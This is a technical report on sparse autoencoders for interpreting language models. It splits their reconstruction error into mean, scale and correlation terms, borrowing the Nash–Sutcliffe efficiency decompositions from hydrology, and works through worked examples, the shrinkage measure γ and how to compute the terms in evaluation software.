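# Splitting sparse autoencoder reconstruction error into bias, scale and correlation

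## Sparse autoencoders, reconstruction error and hydrology's efficiency score

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to help them understand a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector from inside the larger network and rebuilds it as a sum of a few learned directions. If training has gone well, each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise. The rebuilt vector never quite matches the original, and researchers usually summarise the difference with a single number, the squared error, often divided by the variance of the original vectors. Hydrologists use the same ratio in a score called Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which measures how well a computer model reproduces the flow of a river. They have debated the score for decades and have split it into errors in the mean, the variability and the correlation.

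### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces an activation, a vector that may have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds its output to.

Single coordinates can be hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the model represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of coordinates. There are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so they interfere with one another. The interference stays tolerable because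 only a few concepts apply to any one token.

If that is roughly right, then an activation x should be close to a fixed starting point plus a short sum of directions, each with its own strength. An SAE learns the starting point, the directions and a rule for finding the strengths. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version, which in slightly simplified notation is:

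f = ReLU(E(x − x₀) + e)

x̂ = x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts the decoder bias x₀, which is the same vector for every token, then multiplies by a matrix E and adds an encoder bias e. This yields one number for each of the m latents (the units of the hidden layer). ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The result is f, the list of latent activations, nearly all of which are zero in a well-trained SAE.

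The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a direction d. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds x₀ back to give the reconstruction x̂. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and it is normally much larger than the number of coordinates. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. The average number of latents active on one input, L0, is much smaller, typically between 20 and 200.

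Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average, over a large sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latent activations and weighted by the constant λ. With no penalty, the SAE could reconstruct its input well without separating the features in it. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. An SAE could also halve the penalty without changing its output by halving every latent activation and doubling the length of every direction. The standard method prevents this by fixing the length of every direction at one.

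Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no slope for gradient-based training to follow. They use an L1 penalty instead. This penalty depends on how strongly a latent activates as well as whether it activates, so it pushes activations below the true strength of the features they track. This effect is called feature suppression, and several later designs aim, at least in part, to remove it.

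- **L1 SAEs**, also called ReLU or baseline SAEs, are the version above.
- **TopK SAEs**, which Gao and colleagues introduced for language models, keep the k largest latents on each token and set the others to zero. They need no sparsity penalty and train on squared error, plus a small extra term that revives latents which have stopped firing.
- **Gated SAEs**, from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, have one part of the encoder that switches latents on or off and another that sets their strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the switching part.
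- **JumpReLU SAEs**, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a threshold of its own. Anything below the threshold becomes zero and anything above it passes through unchanged. Training penalises the number of active latents directly, using an estimate of the missing slope.

### Explained variance

A squared distance on its own is hard to read. Activations in one layer can be far longer than in another, and an error that would be trivial in the first could be ruinous in the second. Schaefli and Gupta (2007), who were writing about rivers, made the point in general: a measure built on squared errors means something only next to a reference value. The usual reference for an SAE is about the laziest reconstruction possible, which is to output the mean activation x̄ for every token. Dividing by the error of that baseline and subtracting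 from one gives explained variance:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Here i runs over tokens. A perfect SAE scores 1, one that does only as well as the mean scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. The ratio subtracted from 1 is the unexplained fraction, 1 − R².

The names vary from paper to paper. *SharedSAE* (2026), which fits one dictionary to several language models, uses this formula for evaluation and calls it the fraction of variance explained. Its training loss instead divides each token's error by the squared length of that token's activation, without subtracting a mean. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large release of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports the unexplained fraction. Gao and colleagues also report the unexplained fraction, but call it normalised squared error.

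Some papers, such as *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), report the mean squared distance without the division. That paper follows the protocol of a shared test suite that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAEBench*. In one of its comparisons, the error goes from 2.35 to 2.36. These figures can be fairly compared because they concern the same activations, but comparing either with a figure from another model would tell us little.

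Most SAE papers report the squared error alongside a behavioural test, which replaces the original activation with the reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. But the single squared-error figure is still the standard measure of reconstruction accuracy itself in 2026.

### The same formula for rivers

A rainfall–runoff model takes in rain, temperature and the like, and puts out a simulated river flow for each day or hour. In 1970 J. E. Nash and J. V. Sutcliffe published *River flow forecasting through conceptual models part I*, the paper from which hydrologists take their standard way of scoring such a model against the gauge. Mathevet, Michel and colleagues (2006), in *A bounded version of the Nash-Sutcliffe criterion for better model assessment*, restate the definition. Sum the squared differences between observed and simulated flow, divide by the sum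 of squared differences between observed flow and its own mean, and subtract from one:

NSE = 1 − Σₜ(observedₜ − simulatedₜ)² / Σₜ(observedₜ − mean observed)²

Hydrology's efficiency score becomes the R² of a sparse autoencoder when tokens replace days, activations replace observed flows and reconstructions replace simulated flows. Both scores use the textbook formula for R², but they can fall below zero because the predictions need not come from a fitted regression.

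A flow is a single number while an activation has many coordinates, but this matters little because explained variance is a weighted average of the coordinates' Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies. If coordinate j has total squared error Eⱼ and total squared deviation from its mean Vⱼ, its efficiency is 1 − Eⱼ/Vⱼ. With E and V as the sums of Eⱼ and Vⱼ over all coordinates, weighting each efficiency by Vⱼ/V and adding them up gives 1 − E/V, which is R² for the whole vector. The coordinates that vary most count most, so a handful of very variable ones could dominate the average.

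Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology* that the score is dominant more because of tradition than because anyone has shown it to be technically better. By their account, as computers improved and models and metrics multiplied, the field needed a common yardstick. In 1990 a committee recommended Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency together with two other metrics. A main developer of SWAT, a widely used hydrological model, adopted only Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which established it as the standard.

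SAE researchers seem to have a similar habit, though their field is much younger. Karvonen and colleagues write that many of them default to improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, although the limits of doing so are well known.

### Why hydrologists came to distrust a single number

Some of the complaints concern the baseline, which is the mean flow. Where snowmelt brings a flood every spring, the mean is a very poor guess for any given day, so even a weak model beats it easily. Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, checked the published output of 18 models. The models scored highest in strongly seasonal catchments but simulated change from year to year worse there.

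Another complaint is that the score has no lower limit. Mathevet and colleagues ran three models on 313 river basins. The best model had a median score of about 0.72 but a worst score of about −8, so a few failed basins can pull an average far down.

The criticism that matters most for SAEs comes from Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), who pointed out in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* that many different mixtures of error in the mean, the variability and the correlation produce the same score. An invented example illustrates this with a one-coordinate activation, observed on eight tokens, and three faulty reconstructions of it.

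| | Values on the eight tokens | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3 | |
| Shifted | 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 0.75 |
| Halved | 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0, 0, −0.5, −1, −1.5 | 0.75 |
| Swapped | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, −3, −2, −1 | 0.75 |

The original values have mean zero and their squares sum to 32. Each reconstruction has a total squared error of 8, so each scores 1 − 8/32 = 0.75. But the three need different repairs. Subtracting one from every output fully fixes the shifted version, and doubling every output fully fixes the halved one. The swapped version already has the correct mean and spread, but two tokens have each other's values. No shift improves it, and the best rescaling raises the score only from 0.75 to 0.77. In an SAE, the shift would suggest a problem with the decoder bias, and the halving would suggest that latent activations are too weak. Fixing the swap would require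 a better encoder or better directions.

The case study by Gupta and colleagues shows the method's appeal and its limits on a real model. They calibrated a simple rainfall–runoff model on 49 Austrian basins and then tested it on later years. When they calibrated for Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, the median score fell from 0.76 in the calibration years to 0.59 in the test years. That drop alone gives a modeller very little to act on. The separate parts were more informative because they showed that the correlation had worsened, the error in the mean had become more scattered, and the models still understated the variability of the flow, as they had during calibration.

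Different parts also depended on different parameters. Two parameters that govern how much rain runs off and how much evaporates mainly affected the mean flow. Others, which set how fast the simulated stores of water drain, affected the variability. The separation was imperfect because the first two also affected the variability and could compensate for each other. A bad value in one part therefore narrows down the possible causes without quite identifying the one responsible.

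Gupta and colleagues recommended reporting the parts alongside the total, and also combined the parts into a new score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE). In "Friends don't let friends use NSE or KGE", Williams (2025) argued that both scores conflate a model's accuracy with the river's variability and that hydrologists should replace them. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, grant that the concerns are valid.

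### Carrying the split over

There is some reason to expect that splitting explained variance into components shows what is wrong with an SAE better than explained variance alone. SAEs have at least one well-documented fault, feature suppression, that should show up mainly as an error of scale, and the undivided score mixes this error with all the others.

Reconstruction error also calls for more caution with SAEs than in hydrology, because a hydrologist wants the simulated flow itself, while an SAE researcher mostly wants the dictionary and uses reconstruction to get it. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs and found that gains on proxy measures such as reconstruction did not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. No split of the squared error can reveal a fault in the dictionary that leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

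A brief search found no work that applies Nash–Sutcliffe or Kling–Gupta efficiency to SAEs by name, but it could easily have missed a paper. The absence of such work would not be very surprising. Melsen, Puy and Saltelli (2024), in *Lock-ins and path dependency in evaluation metrics used for hydrological models*, found from publication records that the Nash–Sutcliffe score belongs to the culture of hydrology and does not appear in neighbouring fields. That is probably too strong, since geophysicists and environmental scientists also use it, but machine learning researchers have their own names for the same quantity and little reason to look for hydrology's name.

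Parts of the split already exist in the SAE literature. Explained variance uses the mean activation as its baseline. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues define a relative reconstruction bias, γ, as the number that all reconstructions should be divided by to minimise squared error, and use it to detect reconstructions that are too small. They note in a footnote that even when γ is exactly 1, an imperfect SAE must produce reconstructions whose mean squared length is below that of the inputs. Gupta and colleagues derived nearly the same result for river models in 2009, showing that maximising Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency favours simulated flows that vary too little.

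The algebra that combines these pieces into one decomposition for SAEs is original to this report. Readers can check it line by line, but it doesn't have the authority of a published result. How well the decomposition diagnoses real SAEs has to be tested empirically.

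## Two ways to split squared error into three terms

Gupta and colleagues give two ways to divide the unexplained fraction into errors in mean, scale and correlation. One is their own, and they credit the other to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who published it in 1988. The two splits always have the same total and the same term for the mean. But for an SAE whose reconstructions are too small, their scale terms can differ by a factor of almost three, so anyone who reports a "scale error" needs to say which split they used.

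### From one river to many coordinates

Gupta and colleagues write both splits for a single series of numbers. This report introduces the vector versions, which only require subtracting each coordinate's own mean and then pooling all the coordinates and tokens.

Let x̄ be the mean activation, as before, and let m be the mean reconstruction. Subtracting them leaves a centred activation u = x − x̄ and a centred reconstruction v = x̂ − m, both of which average to zero over the tokens. If "avg" stands for an average over tokens, the ingredients are:

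σ² = avg ‖u‖²

s² = avg ‖v‖²

b = ‖m − x̄‖ / σ

α = s / σ

ρ = avg(u · v) / (σs)

Here σ and s are the pooled standard deviations of the activations and the reconstructions. The mean offset b measures how far apart the two means are, the scale ratio α compares the two standard deviations, and the correlation ρ measures how well the reconstructions follow the activations around their means. Like an ordinary correlation, ρ lies between −1 and 1.

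The error on one token is x̂ − x = (m − x̄) + (v − u). Squaring it produces a cross term, 2(m − x̄) · (v − u). That term averages to zero, because m − x̄ is the same on every token and v − u averages to zero. This leaves:

avg ‖x̂ − x‖² = ‖m − x̄‖² + avg ‖v‖² + avg ‖u‖² − 2 avg(u · v)

Dividing everything by σ² gives the unexplained fraction:

1 − R² = b² + α² + 1 − 2αρ

Both splits are rearrangements of this line.

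A drawback of pooling is that every coordinate has to share one α. Suppose an activation has two equally variable coordinates, and an SAE's only error is to make one 20% too large and the other 20% too small. The unexplained fraction is 0.04, and analyzing each coordinate separately would attribute all of it to scale. With pooling, α ≈ 1.02 and ρ ≈ 0.98. Both splits attribute more than 95% of the error to correlation, because no single multiplier can fix both coordinates.

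In return, b, α and ρ depend only on lengths and dot products, so rotating the coordinate system doesn't change them, though it would change a split made coordinate by coordinate. This is probably a good trade for SAEs, since single coordinates often mean little on their own.

### The two splits

To get the split that Gupta and colleagues proposed, replace α² + 1 with (1 − α)² + 2α, which is the same thing, and collect the terms:

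**Gupta:** 1 − R² = b² + (1 − α)² + 2α(1 − ρ)

To get Murphy's, replace α² − 2αρ with (ρ − α)² − ρ²:

**Murphy:** 1 − R² = b² + (ρ − α)² + (1 − ρ²)

Expanding the brackets in either split gives b² + α² + 1 − 2αρ, so the totals agree for every SAE and every set of tokens.

The difference is easier to see geometrically. Suppose we concatenate the centred activations from all the tokens into one long vector, do the same with the centred reconstructions, and choose units in which the activation vector has length 1. The reconstruction vector then has length α, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is ρ. Apart from the mean offset, the error is the line joining their tips. Its squared length is 1 + α² − 2αρ, by the law of cosines.

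In Murphy's split, the perpendicular from the tip of the activation vector to the line through the reconstruction vector meets that line at a distance ρ from the origin, while the reconstruction ends at α. By Pythagoras, the squared error is the squared gap along the line, (ρ − α)², plus the squared length of the perpendicular, 1 − ρ². Rescaling the reconstruction moves its tip along the line but doesn't change the perpendicular. Since 1 − ρ² depends only on the angle between the two vectors, "directional error" is a reasonable name for it.

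Gupta's split compares the lengths of the two vectors instead. Its scale term, (1 − α)², is the squared difference between those lengths. Its correlation term, 2α(1 − ρ), is α times the squared distance between the vectors after both are rescaled to length 1.

In the eight-token example from the previous section, the two splits agree on the shifted and halved versions but disagree on the swapped one. The shifted version has b = 0.5, so both splits assign its whole error of 0.25 to the mean. The halved version has α = 0.5 and ρ = 1, and both assign 0.25 to scale. The swapped version has α = 1 and ρ = 0.875. Gupta's split assigns its whole error of 0.25 to correlation, because the spread is already right. Murphy's assigns 0.234 to directional error and 0.016 to conditional bias, because shrinking the swapped outputs by an eighth would slightly reduce the squared error.

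Duc and Sawada (2023), in *A signal-processing-based interpretation of the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency*, object to reading the score as a combination of separate criteria. They argue that one can say the score measures overall performance but cannot separate what each criterion contributes. This is right algebraically, because the total contains the product −2αρ and so cannot be rewritten as a function of α plus a function of ρ. Gupta's scale term depends only on α and Murphy's directional error depends only on ρ, but Gupta's correlation term and Murphy's conditional bias each depend on both.

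We can still ask how much error a particular repair would remove. Duc and Sawada separate the error that a shift can remove from the rest. Murphy's split does the same, then separates out the error that a single rescaling can remove.

### What "bias" means

The word "bias" has at least four meanings in this subject. The decoder bias x₀ is a parameter of the SAE. The mean offset b is what many statisticians would call bias, and Murphy calls its square the unconditional bias. The conditional bias is (ρ − α)². Rajamanoharan and colleagues call γ the relative reconstruction bias.

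The decoder bias x₀ and the mean offset are easy to confuse. An SAE's latents are never negative, so their average contribution to the reconstruction is usually not zero. The mean reconstruction can therefore equal the mean activation even when x₀ is far from it. Checking for a mean offset requires averaging the reconstructions, not just inspecting x₀.

Shrinkage contributes to the conditional bias. The word "conditional" comes from forecasting, where a forecast is compared with the average outcome over all the occasions on which it was given. Suppose a one-coordinate activation has mean zero, and the original activations average 2.4 over all tokens where the SAE outputs 2. The SAE is then too low by 0.4 on average for those tokens. If it is also too high by 0.4 on average when it outputs −2, the errors can cancel in the overall mean, leaving the SAE with a conditional bias but no mean offset.

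Gupta and colleagues connect this to the regression line that predicts the observed values from the simulated ones, which has slope ρ/α. Murphy had noted that the conditional bias vanishes only when this slope equals 1. In the example above, the slope is 2.4/2 = 1.2, so the SAE's outputs are too small. A slope below 1 would mean that they are too large, which also counts as conditional bias. The conditional bias term is squared, so it doesn't show the direction, which is one reason to report γ next to it.

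Duc and Sawada point out that Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency implicitly assumes a regression line with slope 1 and no offset, and that real models rarely meet this assumption. If one fits a slope and an offset first, the unexplained share of variance is 1 − ρ². The same holds for an SAE when the fit uses one slope for the entire vector and a separate offset for each coordinate. A slope of 1 is a fairly weak guarantee for a vector, because the pooled slope could be 1 even if some outputs were too small and others too large.

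### Shrinkage and γ

Rajamanoharan and colleagues define γ as the value of g that minimises avg ‖x̂/g − x‖². Writing k for 1/g and expanding the square gives:

k² avg ‖x̂‖² − 2k avg(x̂ · x) + avg ‖x‖²

This is a parabola in k, and its lowest point is at k = avg(x̂ · x) / avg ‖x̂‖². Since γ is the reciprocal of that value:

γ = avg ‖x̂‖² / avg(x̂ · x)

Their paper gives the same formula. It applies to the raw vectors, whose means can affect the answer. With centred vectors, the numerator becomes s², which equals α²σ², and the denominator becomes avg(u · v), which equals ρασ². Cancelling leaves:

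γ = α/ρ

The denominator is ρασ² because ρ is defined as avg(u · v)/(σs) and s = ασ. So γ is α/ρ, the reciprocal of the regression slope ρ/α. If an SAE has γ below 1, then α is below ρ, and its reconstructions vary too little for their correlation with the activations.

Substituting α = γρ into the conditional bias gives:

(ρ − α)² = ρ²(1 − γ)²

Dividing the centred reconstructions by γ changes the scale ratio from α to α/γ, which is ρ, and leaves the correlation unchanged. The conditional bias falls to zero and the other two terms in Murphy's split do not change, so the total falls by ρ²(1 − γ)².

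This correction doesn't require retraining the SAE. The corrected reconstruction is x̄ + (x̂ − m)/γ, which also removes the mean offset. It can be built into the SAE by dividing every latent activation by γ and replacing the decoder bias x₀ with x̄ + (x₀ − m)/γ. Dividing by a positive number doesn't switch any latent on or off, so L0 stays the same. The remaining error is 1 − ρ². Reducing it would take a better encoder, better directions, or at least a correction with more than one multiplier.

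It is easy to measure shrinkage the wrong way round, by finding the multiple of the activation that comes closest to the reconstruction and reading a multiple of 0.81 as 19% shrinkage. That multiple is the slope for predicting reconstructions from activations, which Gupta and colleagues show is ρα. When γ is 1, no rescaling would improve the reconstructions, but the multiple equals ρ², which is below 1 for every imperfect SAE. The distinction is subtle, and an earlier version of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper had an error in its derivation of γ, which they thank a reader, Sam Marks, for finding.

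With principal component analysis (PCA), reconstructions can be smaller than the originals without any shrinkage in the sense of γ. PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most. Suppose someone keeps enough of them to cover 81% of the variance and discards the rest. The reconstruction then lies in the kept directions and the error lies in the discarded ones, so the two are at right angles. Here α and ρ are both 0.9 and γ is exactly 1. The reconstructions have 81% of the original variance, but scaling them up would increase the error.

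The conditional bias grows with the square of 1 − γ, so mild shrinkage barely affects the squared error. With ρ = 0.9, the directional error is 0.19, and the bias adds 0.002 when γ is 0.95, 0.008 when γ is 0.9, and 0.032 when γ is 0.8. The same shrinkage adds proportionally more error to an SAE that is otherwise accurate. With ρ = 0.99, the directional error is about 0.020, and a γ of 0.9 increases the error by about half. A researcher looking for shrinkage should therefore check γ itself as well as its contribution to the error.

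### Three SAEs, two of them tied

Consider three invented SAEs for the same activations, none of which has a mean offset.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.8874 |
| Scale ratio α | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.8874 |
| γ = α/ρ | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gupta: scale, (1 − α)² | 0.0100 | 0.0625 | 0.0127 |
| Gupta: correlation, 2α(1 − ρ) | 0.1800 | 0.1500 | 0.1998 |
| Murphy: conditional bias, (ρ − α)² | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 |
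| Murphy: directional error, 1 − ρ² | 0.1900 | 0.1900 | 0.2125 |
| Unexplained fraction | 0.1900 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |

B and C tie on the single score. But multiplying B's centred reconstructions by 1.2 lowers its error to 0.19 and gives it the same numbers as A, while no multiplier improves C. If B and C were otherwise equal, B would be the better one to keep.

The two splits divide B's error quite differently. Gupta's scale term is 0.0625, or 29% of the error, while Murphy's conditional bias term is 0.0225, or 11%. Only Murphy's term measures how much error rescaling would remove, since the best rescaling lowers the error by 0.0225, from 0.2125 to 0.19.

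Removing the 0.0625 scale term in Gupta's split would not reduce B's total error by 0.0625. It would require multiplying B's reconstructions by 1.33, which raises α to 1. The correlation term contains α, so it would rise from 0.15 to 0.20, and the total would fall only from 0.2125 to 0.20. That reduction of 0.0125 is a fifth of the scale term and less than the best rescaling achieves. For A, Gupta's split shows a scale error of 0.01, but removing it by raising α to 1 would increase the total from 0.19 to 0.20.

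Gupta's scale term is larger than the conditional bias whenever γ is 1 or less and ρ is below 1, because the scale ratio α is then further from 1 than from ρ. When reconstructions are too large, the conditional bias can exceed the scale term. For example, an SAE with ρ = 0.9 and α = 1 has a scale term of 0 in Gupta's split but a conditional bias of 0.01.

Another problem with Gupta's correlation term, for anyone studying shrinkage, is that it falls as α falls. A and B have the same correlation, but the term is 0.18 for A and 0.15 for B, which could be misread as B's reconstructions pointing in better directions. The term can be even smaller for an SAE with a lower correlation if it shrinks its reconstructions enough. With ρ = 0.88 and α = 0.60, the term is 0.144, although the total error is 0.304. A researcher who raised the L1 penalty and watched only this term could see it fall and wrongly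 conclude that the dictionary was improving.

Gupta and colleagues divide each term by the sum of the three terms to get its share. Such percentages can mislead in a similar way, because a term's share can grow either when the term grows or when the others shrink. Reporting the terms themselves is safer.

Gupta's split is also valid. It measures how far the spread of the reconstructions is from the spread of the activations, and someone who needs the two spreads to match may prefer it. Murphy's split is better for finding out how much a simple repair would reduce the error.

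### Computing the terms

Every term in both splits comes from six running totals, which a program can collect in one pass through the data:

- the number of tokens, n
- the sum of the activations, a vector
- the sum of the reconstructions, a vector
- the sum of ‖x‖²
- the sum of ‖x̂‖²
- the sum of x · x̂

Dividing the sums by n gives the mean vectors x̄ and m and the three averages avg ‖x‖², avg ‖x̂‖² and avg(x · x̂). Then:

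σ² = avg ‖x‖² − ‖x̄‖²

s² = avg ‖x̂‖² − ‖m‖²

c = avg(x · x̂) − x̄ · m

The last of these, c, is the pooled covariance avg(u · v). The terms follow directly:

b² = ‖m − x̄‖² / σ²

α = s / σ

ρ = c / (σs)

γ = s² / c

For activations with 2,000 coordinates, the totals consist of 4,004 numbers, however many tokens there are. The program can add totals from different batches or machines, and it never needs to store the activations or know their mean in advance.

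If a training run already logs the squared error, there is no need to compute the dot product separately. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the identity 2x · x̂ = ‖x‖² + ‖x̂‖² − ‖x − x̂‖² to obtain γ from the two squared lengths and the reconstruction loss, which makes γ easy to track during training. The same substitution works here if the loss is a sum over coordinates. A loss averaged over coordinates must first be multiplied by the number of coordinates.

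When the mean activation is much longer than the typical deviation from it, σ² is a small difference between two large numbers, and low-precision arithmetic may lose most of its digits. It helps to keep the totals in double precision and to subtract a rough guess at the mean from both x and x̂ before adding them up. The guess need not be accurate, because subtracting the same fixed vector from both leaves b, α and ρ unchanged.

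A few checks catch most mistakes. Using the activations as their own reconstructions should give b = 0 and α = ρ = 1. Using x̄ + 0.8(x − x̄) as the reconstruction should give b = 0, ρ = 1 and α = γ = 0.8. For a real SAE, the three terms of each split should add up to the unexplained fraction computed directly from the errors. All the totals must cover the same tokens. Karvonen and colleagues leave out the special tokens that mark the beginning, end and padding of a text, because some existing SAEs were never trained on them.

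### What evaluation software already logs

SAEBench is the obvious place to look for these quantities. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin calls it the de facto standard suite for evaluating SAEs. Chanin advises against using two of its metrics, but those concern how well an SAE separates concepts and don't affect the algebra here. According to its documentation, SAEBench can evaluate any SAE from SAELens, a widely used library for training and loading SAEs, and any custom SAE with encoding and decoding functions.

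In the post that launched the suite, Karvonen and colleagues list its measures of reconstruction. For activations these are mean squared error, fraction of variance explained and cosine similarity. They also list two measures of shrinkage, the relative reconstruction bias and an "L2 ratio", which compares the lengths of the reconstructions and the originals. Most of the ingredients of the split therefore have a close relative in the logs:

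| Quantity | Closest logged metric | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| R² | Fraction of variance explained | May average over tokens differently |
| Scale ratio α | L2 ratio | Measures lengths from zero, not from the mean |
| Correlation ρ | Cosine similarity | Measures angles from zero, not from the mean |
| γ = α/ρ | Relative reconstruction bias | Uses raw vectors in the published definition |
| Mean offset b | None listed | |

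The caution about R² comes from StefanHex, a forum user who quoted a line of the evaluation code and read it as dividing error by variance for each token, then averaging over tokens. The formula for R² sums over tokens before dividing. StefanHex was in touch with the SAEBench developers about changing this or offering both versions, and thought SAELens would probably need the same change. Logged values may therefore depend on the software version, so it is worth checking which one produced them.

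With a properly pooled R² and a centred γ, two numbers are enough to recover Murphy's split for an SAE with no mean offset. Substituting α = γρ into the unexplained fraction and solving for ρ² gives:

ρ² = R² / (γ(2 − γ))

For B, R² is 0.7875 and γ is 0.8333, so ρ² is 0.81 and ρ is 0.90, as expected. The directional error is then 0.19 and the conditional bias is 0.0225. The same calculation can be used to quickly reanalyse published results that report both R² and γ, but it is only approximate if γ was computed from raw vectors. If there is a mean offset, b² must be added to R² in the numerator, and omitting it overstates the directional error.

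Computing the split properly would add little time to an evaluation, because SAE Bench's core evaluation already produces the activations and reconstructions that the six totals need. According to the SAE Bench documentation, that evaluation takes about nine minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, for SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

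## The mean term and the choice of baseline

Both splits start with b², the error that comes from a wrong mean. A river model that simulates too much water year after year can have a large error of this kind. An SAE's decoder bias x₀ can remove this error directly, so b should be close to zero on the training data. The error can be larger on other data. Some published versions of explained variance leave it out.

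The mean also affects the score through the choice of baseline. If reproducing a large constant vector counts toward an SAE's score, the SAE can look far more accurate than it is, and its shrinkage can be almost invisible.

### Why training should remove the offset

The argument is simplest for an encoder that doesn't use the decoder bias x₀. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) writes the standard SAE this way, with latent activations f = ReLU(Ex + e). Changing x₀ then shifts every reconstruction by the same vector and doesn't change the latent activations or the L1 penalty. The slope of the average loss with respect to x₀ is proportional to avg(x̂ − x). At a minimum this slope is zero, so the average residual is zero, x̂ and x have the same mean, and b = 0. Residuals in linear regression also average to zero whenever the fit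 includes an intercept.

Many encoders, including the one in the first section, subtract the decoder bias x₀ from the input, so that f = ReLU(E(x − x₀) + e). Then x₀ also affects the latents, which adds a second term to the slope of the loss with respect to x₀. The result still holds if training also adjusts the encoder bias e. Adding a small vector δ to x₀ and Eδ to e leaves the latents unchanged and shifts every reconstruction by δ. If the loss has zero slope with respect to both biases, it also has zero slope along this combined change, so the average residual is zero. The same argument works for the Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which has two encoder biases.

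Some designs don't have this guarantee:

- Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, use a TopK encoder that subtracts x₀ but has no encoder bias. Training must then choose one vector that suits both the encoder's input and the decoder's output, and the best compromise may leave an average residual.
- The Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time, has no decoder bias at all in the version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) test in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on artificial activations with known features.
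- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, and each must rebuild the input using the same decoder bias. Setting the slope to zero makes the average residuals of all the sizes sum to zero, but the full dictionary's own average residual need not be zero.

The offset may well be small in all three cases.

The argument also assumes that training has finished, but a decoder bias can take a long time to learn a large mean. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) studied this in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured the size of the mean as the ratio ‖x̄‖/σ, the length of the mean activation divided by the pooled standard deviation. On synthetic data with a ratio of 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 training steps. With a ratio of 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% of the distance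 after two million steps.

This doesn't necessarily produce a large b, because the latents learn to rebuild the mean much faster than the bias does. It does harm the dictionary, though. Latents whose encoder directions point away from a large mean can't fire on any input at first, and they start firing only as the bias approaches the mean. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, an ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73 of 187 known biological concepts. An SAE whose bias started at the centre of the activations captured 100 with only 2,048 latents. So when b is small, the reconstruction has the right mean, but the SAE may still have found a poor way to produce it.

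### How the offset can return

The zero-residual condition applies to the average over all training tokens. Suppose nine-tenths of them are prose and one-tenth are code. The overall average is still zero if the average residual on code is nine times as long as the one on prose and points the opposite way. Anyone who evaluates the SAE on code alone will then find an offset.

The same thing can happen when an SAE trained on web text is applied to chat text, and feature suppression is one possible cause. Suppose an L1 penalty makes a latent 0.5 too weak whenever it fires, and the latent fires on 10% of web tokens. Reconstructions would be too low by 0.05 on average along its direction, so training raises the bias x₀ by 0.05. If the latent fires on half of all chat tokens, the average shortfall there is 0.25. The bias still adds only 0.05, so part of the error from the weak latent appears in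 the mean as an offset of 0.20.

It is unclear how large such offsets get in practice, since SAEBench lists no metric for them. Averaging the residual over a sample of the new text gives the offset, and adding that average to the decoder's output removes the offset on that sample.

### Two formulas for explained variance

Papers use the name "explained variance", or a close variant of it, for two different formulas:

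**Total error:** 1 − avg ‖x − x̂‖² / σ²

**Residual variance:** 1 − Σⱼ Var(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) / Σⱼ Var(xⱼ)

Here j runs over coordinates, and the two denominators are equal. The numerators differ because adding a constant to the residual doesn't change its variance, so the second score is higher by exactly b². In the eight-token example, the shifted reconstruction, which is one unit too high everywhere, scores 0.75 on the first formula and 1 on the second.

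Both were in use in 2026. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso divide the total squared error by the total variance. Shin and Kim do the same and report a score of 0.9259 for their main SAE. Chaudhry and colleagues use the residual variance. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) also uses it, for a design whose latents can carry information from one token to the next.

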